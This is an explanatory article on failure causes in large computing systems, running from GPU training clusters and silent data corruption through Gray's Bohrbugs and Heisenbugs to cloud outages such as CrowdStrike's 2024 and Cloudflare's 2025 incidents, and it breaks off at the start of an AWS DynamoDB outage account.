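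The two 78% figures may not cover the same things either. Entries that name a hardware part, plus silent data corruption, add up to 77% for Llama 3 but 65% for the later job. To reach 78% for the later job, Meta must have included some of the reboots, maintenance stops, timeouts or kernel faults, which software can also cause.

New kinds of hardware start with new defects, as immature products did in Gray's study. When Meta began training on AMD GPUs, after using only NVIDIA's, its engineers found problems with memory, with memory access between the chips that make up each GPU, and with silent data corruption. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), they cut the rate of training failures to less than half its peak as they dealt with these problems.

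### Hardware doesn't come first everywhere

Engineers outside Meta have also found hardware to be the main cause of stopped training jobs. *L4* (2025) examined 428 failures of language-model training on one platform. Hardware was the most common root cause, and network faults were the most common type of hardware fault. At ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, hardware inside the servers caused 55.8% of the faults in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, and software inside the servers caused 28%. Memory errors alone, whether corrected or not, accounted for 38.9%. Lablup, which republishes these figures, had only two memory errors among its own 17 failures, and five faults in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server.

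With 17 failures, chance could explain much of the difference. Lablup also detected most faults through error codes from the GPU's driver software. A network card that drops out produces no error code, so Lablup excluded such faults from its analysis, while ByteDance counted them.

But other figures from ByteDance put software slightly ahead of hardware. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 46% of the maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs to software, 41% to hardware, and 13% to the building and its environment. These are shares of faults rather than failures, because a ticket records something that needed attention, whether or not it stopped a job.

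Wan and colleagues list about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. The most common symptom, at 36%, was an error from CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. Overloaded processors or too little memory on servers accounted for 21%, and deliberate restarts to change the code or data for 17%. Explicit GPU memory errors made up only 0.3%. We can't tell from these figures which cause was most common, because a CUDA error may result from a broken chip or from a bug.

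They also traced the causes of 92 incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. All had symptoms, such as a program that hangs, that could come from either the engineers' own code or the underlying infrastructure, which includes some software. The code caused 47 of the incidents and the infrastructure caused 45. Even in large jobs, then, bugs in the engineers' code can be as common as infrastructure faults among the ambiguous cases.

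The size of the job explains part of the disagreement. A platform that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs in three months must run mostly small or short ones, and each has its own program that may contain mistakes. A job on 16,000 GPUs runs one program on a great many parts, any of which can fail. By contrast, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that in one cluster, 6.7% of the short jobs that test saved checkpoints of a model during its training met errors, none of which came from a GPU or NVLink.

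ByteDance's experience also shows why a job that runs a single program can still have many software failures. Its engineers keep changing the code during a run that lasts for months, partly because methods that worked in small tests perform badly at full scale. When a job fails just after one of these changes, they often can't tell whether the new code or a machine caused it. The claim that hardware is again the leading cause of failure is therefore well supported for very large synchronous jobs with fairly stable code, but much less so for GPU clusters in general.

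### Restarting faster, and restarting less

A training run can stop often without losing much time. Meta's Llama 3 run was productive for more than 90% of the elapsed time, and staff had to step in significantly only three times because software handled the other restarts. The job on 32,000 GPUs was productive for 95% to 97% of the time.

Restarting the job after each failure stops working at 100,000 GPUs, because recovery takes longer and failures are more frequent. Setting up connections among the GPUs takes 17 seconds for 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds for 98,000. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Salpekar and colleagues put the total recovery time at up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute recovery leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

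The proposed solution divides the job into groups of several thousand GPUs. Each group holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own data, and the groups exchange corrections at the end of each step. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. The other groups continue, and the restarted group contributes zeros until it has caught up. In tests with 98,000 GPUs, the stall after a failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, which would raise productive time to 80%. This is Gray's modular design on a much larger scale. The parts break as often as before and still cause short stalls, so hardware would still cause the most interruptions, but far less training time would be lost to them.

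A broken GPU can also leave healthy ones idle until it is replaced. Some methods of splitting a model across GPUs link them so closely that one failure reduces what the whole group can do. If 0.1% of GPUs are broken and each group has 64, about 6% of groups contain at least one broken GPU (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). In the cluster simulated in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, more than 0.1% of GPUs were broken for 81% of a 15-day period.

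The formula for N parts assumes that the parts are alike, but in practice a few are much worse than the rest. In Lablup's cluster of 63 servers, 3 accounted for more than half of the times operators withdrew a server from training. Finding the bad servers can therefore matter more than improving the average one.

Two of those three servers had slowed down instead of stopping. A slow part delays a synchronous job as a failed one does, but it may not trigger an error code. Lablup had no measurements of the speed of individual steps, so its operators noticed the slow servers only by comparing sessions. Jobs can also slow down without a hardware fault. Lablup cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU time, mostly because the work was unevenly divided or the software paused to free up memory. A count of interruptions includes none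 of this lost time.

### Silent data corruption

A part can also keep running at full speed but produce wrong answers. *Silent data corruption* is a wrong result from hardware that raises no alarm. For instance, a defective processor might calculate 2 × 3 as 5 under certain conditions and log no error.

In 2021, Meta and Google drew attention to processors that miscalculate. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that made mistakes while decompressing files, which caused rows to go missing from a database. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google called processor cores that occasionally miscalculate "mercurial cores". Both companies were finding a few such faults per several thousand machines, and the Google engineers suspected small manufacturing defects.

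Google's newer measurements suggest that the problem is common and persistent. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have defects that factory tests miss, against an industry expectation of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. This rate did not clearly fall from older to newer generations, although the newer chips underwent more testing. The comparison is uncertain because older platforms have had longer to reveal their bad chips and Google's tests have improved.

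A defective chip fails on only some calculations. For AI chips already known to be defective, Mitra and colleagues found a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. If 1 chip in 1,000 had this error rate, a cluster of 16,384 would have 16 such chips and produce a wrong output about every three days. Meta attributed six stops to silent corruption during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). The chips and counting methods differ, so these rates can differ by a factor of three or so without contradicting each other. Some of the gap may also be errors that nobody noticed.

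The repaired pair does not protect against silent corruption because it depends on fail-fast modules. A spare takes over when the other module stops or reports a fault, and a module that miscalculates does neither. It keeps sending its regular messages and may write the same wrong data to both discs of a pair. To detect the mistake, the system has to do the work twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the cost. It needs a third copy to decide which answer is right. The expense can be justifiable for spacecraft and other critical systems, but Mitra and colleagues consider it too high for ordinary data centres.

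Training is particularly exposed to silent corruption because the GPUs combine their results at every step. One wrong correction from one GPU enters the update that all of them apply, and by the time someone notices, every copy of the model contains the error. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers used the position of those parameters in the model to find the server that had calculated them. Silent corruption or invalid numbers interrupted that job 37 times, and all the interruptions came from seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days.

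A program can easily check its results for infinity or "not a number", the marker for an undefined value, but this check catches very few silent corruptions. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions were infinities or invalid values. The rest were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. In real training, accumulating errors may later turn some of these into infinities, but by then the original error has spread.

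Testing the chips is more promising, but *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 GPUs with silent faults, found that the standard test programs miss more than 60% of defective devices. Whether a fault appears depends on the data and on which unit of the chip processes it. Meta's engineers look for these faults by running the same training steps several times on one server, with all randomness removed, and comparing the results.

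A test before installation can't find a defect that develops afterwards. On one of Google's server platforms, tests in the days before machines entered service found 12% of the defective ones. Later tests found 29%, and analysis of crashes and other suspicious events found 49%. Checks that programmers had built into their services found the remaining 10%. ByteDance attributes many late faults to ageing, while Mitra and colleagues think most chips that degrade do so long before the end of their expected life. Google has limited evidence about physical causes, because it sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and the makers found nothing wrong with 36% of those.

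These chips also distort the statistics on causes of failure. A wrong number from a defective processor usually looks like a software bug, and programmers may search their code for weeks before anyone suspects the machine. If they give up, the failure is recorded as a software failure or as unknown. Hardware may also be blamed wrongly, since some of the chips that Google sent back may have been sound.

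## Software faults and software changes

A spare processor is useful because it rarely breaks at the same time as the one it replaces. A second copy of a program gives less protection because it contains the same mistakes. If an input crashes one copy, it will probably crash every other copy that receives it. One defect can therefore cause a common-mode failure, no matter how many machines run the program.

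*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) describes several such failures among outages of popular internet services. In one, many storage servers lost contact with the same dead server, and all developed the same memory leak, continually claiming memory without releasing it. In another, a primary network device and its backup had the same memory bug.

Gray calculated that keeping a copy of the data at a second site, with different staff, hardware and surroundings, would protect against 75% of Tandem's failures. The other 25% came from software, which both sites would share. But he expected the second site to hide most software faults too, because he thought few of them would happen twice in a row.

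### Bugs that vanish on a second attempt

Gray guessed that about one bug per thousand lines survives design reviews and testing, which would leave about 4,000 in Tandem's 4 million lines of code. Yet software stopped a given system only once in 50 years on average. He thought this was because most of the remaining bugs are easy to mask.

A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom, causes a failure every time the program performs the same operation. For example, a program that can't handle 29 February will fail on every machine throughout that day. Testers find most Bohrbugs because they are easy to reproduce.

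A *Heisenbug* is a software fault that usually disappears when the program tries again. The name refers to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because looking for such a bug may disturb the program enough to make it vanish. For example, a programmer might forget to make two processes take turns updating a list. The processes damage the list only if they both reach it at almost the same instant, so a second attempt nearly always works. Other Heisenbugs depend on a temporary shortage of storage or a brief hardware fault.

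Gray tested this idea on Tandem's spooler, a program that queues documents for printing. When one of the spooler's processes detects an error, that process stops and another retries the operation. In error logs from several dozen systems, the retry failed for only 1 of 132 software faults.

Tandem's machines relied on *process pairs*, in which a primary process does the work on one processor and a backup waits on another. If both executed the same instructions in lockstep, the pair could survive a broken processor but not a Heisenbug, because both processes would reach the bug together and fail. Tandem's primary instead sent the backup a record of its progress before each major step. If the primary stopped, the backup continued from the last record, in slightly different conditions. This method worked very well but was difficult to program.

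Gray preferred a simpler backup that starts with no record of the work in progress. By itself, it would leave jobs half done. Suppose a bank's program for moving $100 between accounts stops after subtracting the money from the first. The backup has no record of the subtraction, so it wouldn't add $100 to the second. A *transaction* solves this by grouping the two changes so that either both take effect or neither does. The system logs each change as it makes it. After the failure, it uses the log to put the $100 back, and the backup repeats the whole transfer from the original request. The second attempt will probably succeed if a Heisenbug stopped the primary, but if it was a Bohrbug, the same request will stop the backup too.

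### How common are Heisenbugs?

The spooler result is weak evidence about software in general. If the 132 faults were independent, the result would be consistent with a true share of repeatable faults of up to about 4%. But Gray counted occurrences rather than distinct bugs, so one frequent Heisenbug could account for most of the 132. The log also contains only faults that the spooler detected, and the spooler is a single program that Tandem had designed to retry.

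Recovery was less successful in MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system, according to figures that Gray took from Mourad and Andrews. About 90% of the faults in its system software had a recovery routine, and the routines kept the system running in 76% of those cases. Gray concluded that they made the time between software failures four times as long. That is right for the faults that had a routine, but across all faults the routines kept the system running in about 68% of cases, which makes the interval about three times as long.

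*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 severe failures from the bug trackers of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, five systems that store or process data across many machines. For 74% of the failures, the right sequence of inputs always reproduced the failure.

One example comes from HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of each block of data on several machines. A user uploaded a block and then added to it. The machine that held the block changed the block's version number from 100 to 101, but the list of blocks waiting to be copied still had 100. When a second machine joined, the first machine's attempt to copy the block to it failed because the numbers didn't match, and every retry would have failed for the same reason.

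The 74% doesn't directly contradict Gray's 1 in 132. Yuan and colleagues studied distinct bugs that users had reported and developers had confirmed, whereas the spooler's log also recorded faults hidden by a retry, which users have little reason to report. Restarting the program may also change the order of events, so a retry can avoid even a failure that is certain to recur after the same sequence of events. The order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. So Heisenbugs could make up most software faults while Bohrbugs cause most of the failures that users see.

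### Faulty recovery code

Masking a fault also requires software. The system has to detect the fault and switch to a backup that works. Gunawi and colleagues found outages caused by flaws at each of these steps.

Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues sampled, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the program detected an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. Faulty error handling contributed to only 25% of the other failures.

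The programmers had anticipated the errors in every case except one, but had often written poor code to handle them. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored the error or merely logged it. In another 8%, it shut down the whole cluster in response to a minor error, because the programmers had written it to catch too broad a class of errors. In 2%, the code was unfinished and contained a note such as "TODO". One such case took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In a further 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake.

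These percentages give little information about what went wrong first, which might have been a broken disc, a bug or a wrong setting. The sample also leaves out errors that programs handled correctly, so it doesn't show how often error handling fails. HBase accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures. Still, all five systems were designed to survive the loss of a machine, and more spare machines would not have corrected the faulty code.

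### When to install a fix

Gray advised both leaving a working system alone and installing every fix immediately. This contradictory advice is easier to follow if some bugs cause failures more often than others. Most of Tandem's customers were slow to install changes. The Tandem study that found so many outages from known bugs recommended that customers install a software fix only if the bug was already causing outages, and otherwise wait for the next major release and test it carefully. Gray thought that hardware was different, because it needed far fewer fixes and neglecting its maintenance was "disastrous in the long term".

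A 1984 paper by E. Adams in IBM's research journal came to similar conclusions about software. As Gray summarised it, most bugs have only a very slim chance of "rediscovery" by another customer after the first report. Adams modelled each defect as causing problems at random, at its own rate. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a small number of defects that caused frequent problems, and customers found these early in the software's life. For most defects found later, Adams thought a typical user would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix, partly because a fix can introduce new defects.

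Gray's figures make this plausible. Tandem's own programs caused about one failure per 60 system-years. If 4,000 bugs were responsible, the average bug would have stopped a given system once in 240,000 years and caused a failure among Tandem's 2,000 or so systems about once in 120 years. A few bugs must have caused failures much more often than average, and many others would never have caused a second failure.

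Suppose a customer will use a system for five more years, and installing a fix has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a failure. The fix is worthwhile if the bug would otherwise cause a failure more than once every 2,500 years on average (5 × 500). For the average Tandem bug, installing the fix would be about a hundred times as risky as not installing it. Customers who wait for a major release can install many fixes at once, but the release also brings new code with new bugs.

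This calculation assumes that bugs are triggered at random. But an attacker who knows about a security flaw can exploit it at will, even if normal use rarely triggers it. Companies that run online services also change their programs constantly to add features. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company, which it calls FAANGCompany, whose engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. Only a small fraction of these changes cause severe incidents, but at 20,000 changes a day, one outage per 100,000 changes would mean an outage every five days.

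The company used to forbid all code changes during important sales periods such as the holiday season. This reduced the risk of outages but slowed its engineers. It now uses a system that adjusts the restrictions to the risk.

### Bugs and upgrades in cloud outages

Gunawi and colleagues studied how often changes cause outages across the industry. They searched the web for news of outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports about 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage, and the team recorded every cause the reports mentioned.

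The reports gave no cause for 355 of the outages (59%). The other 242 had 340 causes in total. The published percentages are shares of those 340 causes, though the paper sometimes describes them as shares of outages. The last column of the table shows shares of the 242 explained outages instead.

| Cause | Outages | Share of causes | Share of explained outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 16% | 22% |
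| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% |
| Bug | 51 | 15% | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% |
| Overload | 31 | 9% | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 8% | 12% |
| Human error | 14 | 4% | 6% |

Upgrades were the most common known cause by only two outages, a lead too small to be meaningful when 355 outages are unexplained. Combining causes is more informative. Upgrades, bugs and configuration problems together contributed to at least 112 outages, or 46% of those with an explanation, allowing for outages that had more than one of these causes. Some of the upgrades were to hardware, such as a power substation, but Gunawi and colleagues probably missed some bugs because they recorded one only if a report explicitly mentioned a bug or software error.

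Many of the upgrades passed testing but failed in service. One new feature had a memory bug that appeared only under heavy use. Automating upgrades didn't always help. One faulty upgrade script reinstalled the software on live machines that held active data. Neither upgrades nor bugs clearly became less common as causes of failure over the seven years, although changes in news coverage could hide a trend.

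More recent collections have fewer unexplained failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 public incident reports with 911 root causes. The reports come from only five cloud systems, and 429 of them (45%) come from the software company Atlassian. Any ranking of causes based on all the reports would therefore depend heavily on Atlassian's products and on how its staff write reports.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services. Instead of published information, it uses the company's internal incident database, which includes the discussions of the engineers who dealt with each incident. It covers only severe incidents for which the engineers had described the cause in detail. This makes the classification more reliable, but incidents without a detailed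 description may have had different causes.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

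According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a way in February to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this feature listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no failure for almost five months because all the tests and earlier files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value.

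One of the new detection rules in July specified a pattern for the 21st field. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, past the end of the list. As with the telephone switch that had room for 1,000 calls, the programmers hadn't included a check for the end of the list. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike had a program that checked each file before release, but the program could not catch this mistake because it relied on the same wrong definition as the file, which specified 21 values.

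CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These precautions didn't apply to the files of detection rules (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the machines that had already crashed. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

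A spare Windows server did not help if it also ran Falcon and received the file. A backup on a different operating system would have been safer, because Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. A trial on a few machines would probably have exposed the fault quickly, because Falcon crashed the next time Windows notified it of communication between programs. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

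### Cloudflare, November 2025

On 18 November 2025, many websites that use Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, showed error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in permissions on one of its databases. A query to this database generated a list of features, the traits of a web request that a machine-learning model uses to distinguish bots from people. After the change, the query also covered a second set of tables, so the list contained duplicates.

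Cloudflare's routing program reserved memory for up to 200 features and normally used about 60. The new feature list had more than 200, and the program stopped. Cloudflare wrote that the file containing the list had doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. Either the list more than tripled, or it started with well over 60 features.

Engineers were introducing the permission change to one part of the database at a time. But the list went out to the entire network every few minutes, so the gradual rollout offered little protection and made the failure harder to diagnose. Each new list was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers first suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time. They eventually restored an earlier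 list, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

Cloudflare was using two versions of its routing program, and both mishandled the list. The newer one stopped with an error. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many ordinary visitors. Gray wanted faulty modules to stop, as the newer version did, but he assumed a backup could take over. Cloudflare's other machines received the same list, so they were exposed to the same fault.

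Both companies sent out these files quickly because attackers often change their methods. Testing a file on a few machines first delays protection for everyone else. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases despite this delay, and it lets customers choose when to install the files. Cloudflare planned to check its own files as strictly as data from users, and to add more switches that disable a feature across its whole network. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks after the earlier one.

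### Is a bad configuration file a software fault?

CrowdStrike blames a bug in the program that checked its file. It also describes the file as "configuration data; it is not code", which might suggest an operator error, since operators configure systems. In its detailed account, Cloudflare gives the permission change as the trigger, but in a summary of the same outage it blames "a bug in generation logic".

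A useful way to tell a software fault from an operator's mistake is to check whether the file or setting followed the system's own rules. CrowdStrike's engineers used a field that the definition allowed, but Falcon couldn't handle it, so this was a software fault even though the new file triggered the crash. At Cloudflare, no operator wrote the list. The permission change worked as intended, but the query relied on an old assumption about which tables it could see, and the routing program couldn't handle the result. These were also software faults. Sending each file to every machine at once made both outages much larger, but that was a deliberate policy rather than an operator's mistake.

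The test has a different result if an operator enters a forbidden value or applies a valid setting in the wrong place. In a 2014 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, an operator mistakenly applied a configuration change to the entire infrastructure during an upgrade, which exposed a bug in some servers. The outage involved both an operator error and a software fault, and Gunawi and colleagues recorded it under upgrade, configuration, human error and bug.

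Valid settings can trigger failures more often than wrong ones. Configuration changes helped trigger 23% of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample, but only 30% of those cases involved a wrong setting. In most of the others, someone had correctly turned on a rarely used feature. The sample probably understates the share of wrong settings because it comes from bug trackers, and users are more likely to discuss their own configuration mistakes in forums.

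When a report mentioned only "a configuration problem", Gunawi and colleagues recorded the cause as configuration without guessing whether a bug or a person was responsible. Counting all 34 configuration outages as software faults raises the number of outages involving bugs from 51 to 72, or from 21% to 30% of those with a known cause. Counting them as human errors instead raises that category from 14 to 39, or from 6% to 16%.

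## Networks, power and shared services

The Cloudflare outage stopped websites whose own servers and programs were working normally. Few online services now run entirely on equipment that their owners control. When a customer opens a shop's app, her phone looks up the shop's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Routers pass her request along fibre-optic cables that may belong to several companies. At the data centre, a load balancer sends the request to one of many servers, an identity service checks who she is, and a database looks up her order. The shop may rent all of this from a cloud provider in a single *region*, a group of data centres in one part of the world. The phone, the network equipment and the data centre all need electricity.

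A cloud service can depend on dozens of underlying systems, some of which also depend on each other, according to *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017).

### How availability falls along a chain

If a service needs n other services, and they fail independently, the best availability it can have is the product of theirs:

availability = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

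If a service depends on ten others, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, its availability is at most 0.999¹⁰, or about 99.0%. Each of the ten is down for about 9 hours a year, but the service that depends on them is down for about 87. With fifty dependencies, availability falls to 95.1% and downtime rises to about 18 days a year.

A service with ten dependencies needs each to be available about 99.99% of the time to reach 99.9% availability itself, and even that leaves no time for the service's own failures. Google engineers call this the "rule of the extra 9" (ACM Queue, 2017).

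The formula applies to what Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls hard dependencies, where an interruption in one system directly interrupts another. A shop that can't reach its recommendation service can still sell things, so that service's availability is left out of the multiplication. Nobody can give a reliable figure for some of the inputs, such as the availability of internet routing, and AWS's *Availability with dependencies* warns that the result is only a rough order of magnitude.

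Assuming that services fail independently can make estimated downtime too high or too low. If the ten services fail only when a shared database fails, they all go down together, and the shop is down for 9 hours a year instead of 87. The estimate can be too low when one service is a spare for another. Two interchangeable services with 99.9% availability would both be down for only about 30 seconds a year if they failed independently. But if both need the same name service, which has 99.99% availability, they will both be down for at least 53 minutes a year.

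### Planned work on Google's network

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) analysed 103 reports by Google staff on large network failures over two years. The failures affected the networks inside data centres, the network connecting the data centres and the network carrying traffic to users. About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. Google's target for its most important traffic was at most a few minutes of downtime a month.

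Nearly 70 of the failures happened during planned work on the part of the network that failed, such as upgrading software or replacing a component, though the work wasn't always the cause. Google scheduled 58 such operations in a typical week, not counting some automated ones. Software bugs caused nearly 35 failures, some of which also happened during planned work.

In one case, engineers changing the power supply to a data centre's network planned to switch off 30% of the switches at a time. They expected to lose about 30% of the capacity and judged this safe, but they lost more than half because of how the network and its power supply were laid out. Govindan and colleagues classified this as a mistake in assessing risk. Another analyst might have classified it as a power or overload failure.

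They sorted the causes into 19 categories, none of which accounted for more than 13 failures, and concluded that there was "no dominant root cause". With so many categories, no single one was likely to dominate. The reports also don't show how often each kind of failure happened, because Google's staff wrote one only for a failure they hadn't seen before, so a recurring fault would count once.

In *CAPA*, Liu, Scott and colleagues attribute at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations, their term for planned work. They describe a system that prevents changes to a piece of equipment until traffic has moved elsewhere, and blocks the move if too little capacity would remain. It also limits how many sites can change at once.

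The annual rate of incidents fell by more than 73% after Google introduced this system. Over five years, the total duration of incidents related to management operations fell by 82%, after adjusting for the growth of the network. Liu and colleagues credit the system with most of the improvement. They built it themselves and had no comparison group, but they say it was Google's main investment in the reliability of these networks during that time.

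If management operations caused 58% of outages beforehand, and those outages became 73% less frequent while outages from other causes stayed as frequent, the share caused by management operations would fall to about 27%. Another cause could then easily be the most common.

### What Facebook's repair software left over

Facebook's engineers write a report whenever a network problem affects the company's software, even if users notice nothing. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) examined thousands of these incidents from 2011 to 2018. The last column of the table leaves out undetermined causes.

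| Cause | Share | Share of known causes |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | 29% | – |
| Maintenance | 17% | 24% |
| Hardware | 13% | 18% |
| Misconfiguration | 13% | 18% |
| Software bugs | 12% | 17% |
| Accidents, such as unplugging the wrong device | 11% | 15% |
| Too little capacity | 5% | 7% |

Meza and colleagues conclude that human errors were twice as common as hardware errors. Their count of human errors combines misconfiguration with software bugs, which many analysts would keep separate. Grouping maintenance, misconfiguration and accidents instead gives 58% of the known causes. Google's figure for management operations is also 58%, but the categories differ enough that the exact match is a coincidence.

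As at Tandem, hardware comes low on the list partly because of masking. In April 2018, repair software fixed 99.7% of failures in the switches that connect each rack of servers. Half of all automatic repairs just turned a port off and on again. The software fixed only 75% of failures in core devices, which connect the data centres, because many of these run their manufacturers' own programs. In 2017, core devices averaged one incident per 4.5 years of operation, and rack switches averaged one per 1,100 years or so. Repair software explains only part of this difference, since a failed core device also affects far more servers.

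*Understanding Network Failures in Data Centers* also found that ordinary data-centre switches were highly reliable and that load balancers were less so.

Facebook reduced maintenance failures much as Google did. Before 2014, its engineers often repaired devices that were still carrying traffic. One type of switch had 1.7 incidents per device in 2013. Engineers then made sure to move traffic off a device before repairing it. The average time between incidents for these switches grew about 100-fold between 2014 and 2016.

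Outside its data centres, Facebook relies on fibre links from other companies. Each site where its network meets the internet has at least three links, and the site fails only when all of them are down. For the median supplier, links failed every 2,326 hours and took 13 hours to repair. If three such links failed independently, all three would be down together about once in 2,900 years. But half of Facebook's sites failed more often than once every 2.3 months.

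The gap is much too large to come from using medians. Either the links often fail together, perhaps because they run through the same cable or trench, or the figures for suppliers and sites don't cover the same events. Still, none of Facebook's data centres had been disastrously cut off from the rest, because the company could usually send traffic another way.

Network failures can also have many causes at once. *NetCause* (2026) examines 31 incidents of lost data at a large cloud provider whose engineers had identified the causes, and reports an average of 5.4 root causes per incident. Link problems were the largest category, with more than a third of the incidents. Most incidents still fell into a single category, presumably because several faulty links count as several causes. Choosing one category per incident therefore loses less information than the average suggests.

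### Three leading causes in one report

Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, publishes a yearly study of outages. The latest, *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), draws on three main sources, and the leading cause of outages is different in each.

| Source | What it counts | Sample | Leading cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of data-centre operators, spring 2025 | Main cause of the data centre's most recent impactful outage | 96 answers | Power (45%) |
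| Survey on resilience, February and March 2026 | Most common cause of any IT service outage in three years | 403 answers | Networking |
| News, social media and other public reports, 2025 | Cause of each outage | 122 outages | Fibre and cables |

These results are consistent. Suppose a bank has six short network outages in three years, followed by a power failure that closes its data centre for a day. The bank would truthfully answer "power" in the first survey and "networking" in the second. If an anchor cuts an undersea cable and disconnects a country from the internet, that outage goes on the public list, although no data centre has failed.

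The 45% for power represents about 43 of 96 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the drop from 54% a year earlier could easily be chance. If the drop is real, power failures have become less frequent as well as a smaller share of outages, because the proportion of operators reporting an impactful outage in the previous three years also fell, to 50%.

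In the second survey, each organisation named its most common cause of IT service outages, so an organisation with one outage counts as much as one with fifty. More than one in five respondents named power. Donnellan and colleagues describe this as the share of outages caused by power, but it is a share of respondents. Nearly one in five respondents had no outages. Networking's lead was smaller than in previous years.

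Uptime rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor", because they mostly cover large failures of consumer services and often lack details. It considers them useful mainly for trends. Cable outages in 2025 were more than twice their long-term average. They take a long time to fix, as they did in Kuhn's telephone study. The share of public outages lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row.

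The labels "power" and "networking" cover several kinds of fault. A data centre normally has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that keeps it running until its generators start. Uptime therefore doesn't expect a failure of the public electricity grid to be the primary cause of an outage. If the grid fails and the generators don't start, the primary cause is the fault on site. Respondents who had power outages most often blamed the UPS, followed by transfer switches and generators. European telecoms regulators, by contrast, count power cuts themselves as technical causes.

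Respondents with network outages most often blamed configuration or change-management failures. Many of these would count as software faults or operator errors in other studies. Uptime mostly treats human error as a contributing factor, so it does not count it among the primary causes.

These figures provide little evidence about data centres for training AI models, most of which opened only recently. Donnellan and colleagues write that some large sites were built quickly with relatively little protection against failure, and that the causes of failure there are not yet well understood. Dense AI equipment also puts more strain on power and cooling.

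### How one database stopped much of AWS

Cloud companies don't always explain their failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) left AWS out of its analysis of causes in 2020 because AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events. However, AWS publishes a detailed account after failures with a "broad and significant customer impact". The description below follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), and all times are Pacific.

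DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and also uses within its own services. Its address leads to a large and constantly changing set of load balancers, so AWS updates the DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates can continue if one copy breaks.

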